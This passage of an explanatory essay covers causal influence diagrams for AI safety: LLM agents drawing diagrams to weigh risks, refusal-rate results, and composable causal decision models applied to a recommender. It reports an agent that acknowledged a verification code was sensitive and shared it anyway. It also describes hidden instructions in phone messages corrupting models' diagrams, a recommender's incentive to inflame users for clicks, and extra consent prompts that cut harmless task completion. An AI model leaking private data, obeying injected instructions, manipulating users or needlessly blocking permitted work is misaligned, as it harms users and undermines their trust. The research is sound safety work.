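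AI developers are better placed than epidemiologists to answer these objections. A programmer can show a simulated user both posts from the same starting point, with the same random numbers, and see which model is right. A programmer can also give the grade predictor two application forms that differ only in the box for gender. This intervention is clear, but it shows only whether the predictor uses the box, not what grade the applicant would have earned if she had been a man.

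Interventions are also routine when systems learn by trial and error. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, argue that every standard reinforcement-learning setting already encodes a structural causal model. Kenton and colleagues expect automatic methods to work best where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations. But the programmer chooses the arrows in a simulator, so she can't learn from an experiment on a simulated user whether real users' opinions respond to posts in the same way.

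### Diagrams drawn by language models

Language models can now draw the diagrams. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, a model receives a task and a list of possible actions, then builds a diagram by calling functions that add nodes and arrows. A checking function looks for loops, disconnected parts and other structural errors. The program turns the diagram into text and puts it in the agent's prompt, with an instruction to consider the consequences of each action. The model can revise the diagram after each step.

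In one test, a user asked an agent to forward the latest message on a phone, and the message contained a verification code. An agent with an ordinary safety prompt said it shouldn't share sensitive information, then shared the code anyway. The agent with a diagram, which included a utility node for privacy violation, asked the user for consent.

The researchers tested the method on phone tasks, 4,050 cases of risky code, and 176 harmful requests such as fraud. Compared with existing safety prompts, it raised GPT-4o's refusals by 54 percentage points on the phone tasks, 16 on the risky code and 13 on the harmful requests. They also compared diagrams that the model could revise with fixed ones.

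| Harmful or risky tasks | Refused with a fixed diagram | Refused with a revised diagram | Cost per action, fixed and revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 37.1% | 80.0% | $0.010, $0.027 |
| Code | 46.4% | 46.9% | $0.005, $0.010 |
| Harmful requests | 85.2% | 86.9% | $0.005, $0.011 |

Revising the diagram mattered most in phone tasks, where dangers often appeared partway through. One user told the agent to follow a friend's suggestion in a text message. The agent could learn only from the conversation that the friend was planning a theft, so the first diagram couldn't have included it.

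The method also made some agents complete fewer harmless phone tasks, mainly because they asked for consent before reading messages. The models all date from 2024, and much more capable ones now exist, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

These results are good evidence that the prompts made agents more careful, but weaker evidence that the diagrams were correct. The agents never applied the graphical rules for incentives. They used the diagrams as notes about what might go wrong, so a list of risks that the model kept up to date might have worked as well. When the smaller GPT-4o-mini drew the diagrams for the code tasks, GPT-4o refused about as often as with its own diagrams. Those diagrams may have been easy to draw, or their quality may not have mattered much.

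The checking function can't help with the sceptic's problem, because a diagram can be free of loops and still omit the most important danger. An attacker can also manipulate the diagram a model draws. Hidden instructions in a message on the phone sometimes led Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B to add incorrect nodes to their diagrams.

Language models make it easy to get many drafts. An analyst could ask several models for diagrams of the same system and investigate every arrow on which they differ. Agreement would be less informative. Models trained on the literature on recommenders would probably all draw a node for influenced opinions, so a system that nobody has written about would be a better test.

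### Diagrams built from tested parts

Engineers often reuse parts that others have tested. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) shows how to do this with models closely related to the structural causal influence model. These models can have open inputs, which are variables with no causes and no assigned probabilities. Two models join wherever a variable in one supplies an open input of the other, and the shared variables form a bridge.

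They also give a test, based on d-separation, for when an analyst can solve the later part first and reuse the answer. If each part has 1,000 possible policies and the bridge has 10 possible values, searching every combination takes 1,000,000 checks, while solving the second part for each bridge value and then solving the first takes about 11,000.

Their main example is a consumer who decides how much to spend this year and next. Savings are normally a sufficient bridge, because next year's choice depends on this year's only through the money left over. But if people who get used to expensive dinners enjoy modest ones less, this year's spending also affects next year's satisfaction directly. The bridge then has to include past spending as well as savings.

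A modeller has to know about a habit of users before she can add it to the diagram. Suppose a team joins two copies of a recommender model, one for each of two days. Among calm users, apolitical posts get 0.45 clicks on average and political posts get 0.4, but political posts also make half of the calm users who see them heated. Those users stay heated and click on political posts the next day with probability 0.6.

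| Variables in the bridge | Two-day clicks if the first post is political | Two-day clicks if it is apolitical | Best first post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the user still has an account | 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85 | 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 | apolitical |
| Account and opinion | 0.40 + 0.525 = 0.925 | 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 | political |

With the smaller bridge, the second copy treats every user as calm at the start of the day. The team would miss the recommender's incentive to heat users on the first day, even if both copies were accurate for calm users. The d-separation test wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it checks only the connections the team has drawn.

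Reusable parts would still remove the need for some of the judgement. A company could test one model of how users respond to posts and reuse it in many diagrams, instead of having each analyst guess. Benthall and Lujan's framework so far covers only one agent, so it couldn't yet join an actor to a critic. If a shared part is missing an arrow, every diagram built from it will have the same gap, though someone who finds the gap can fix all of them at once.
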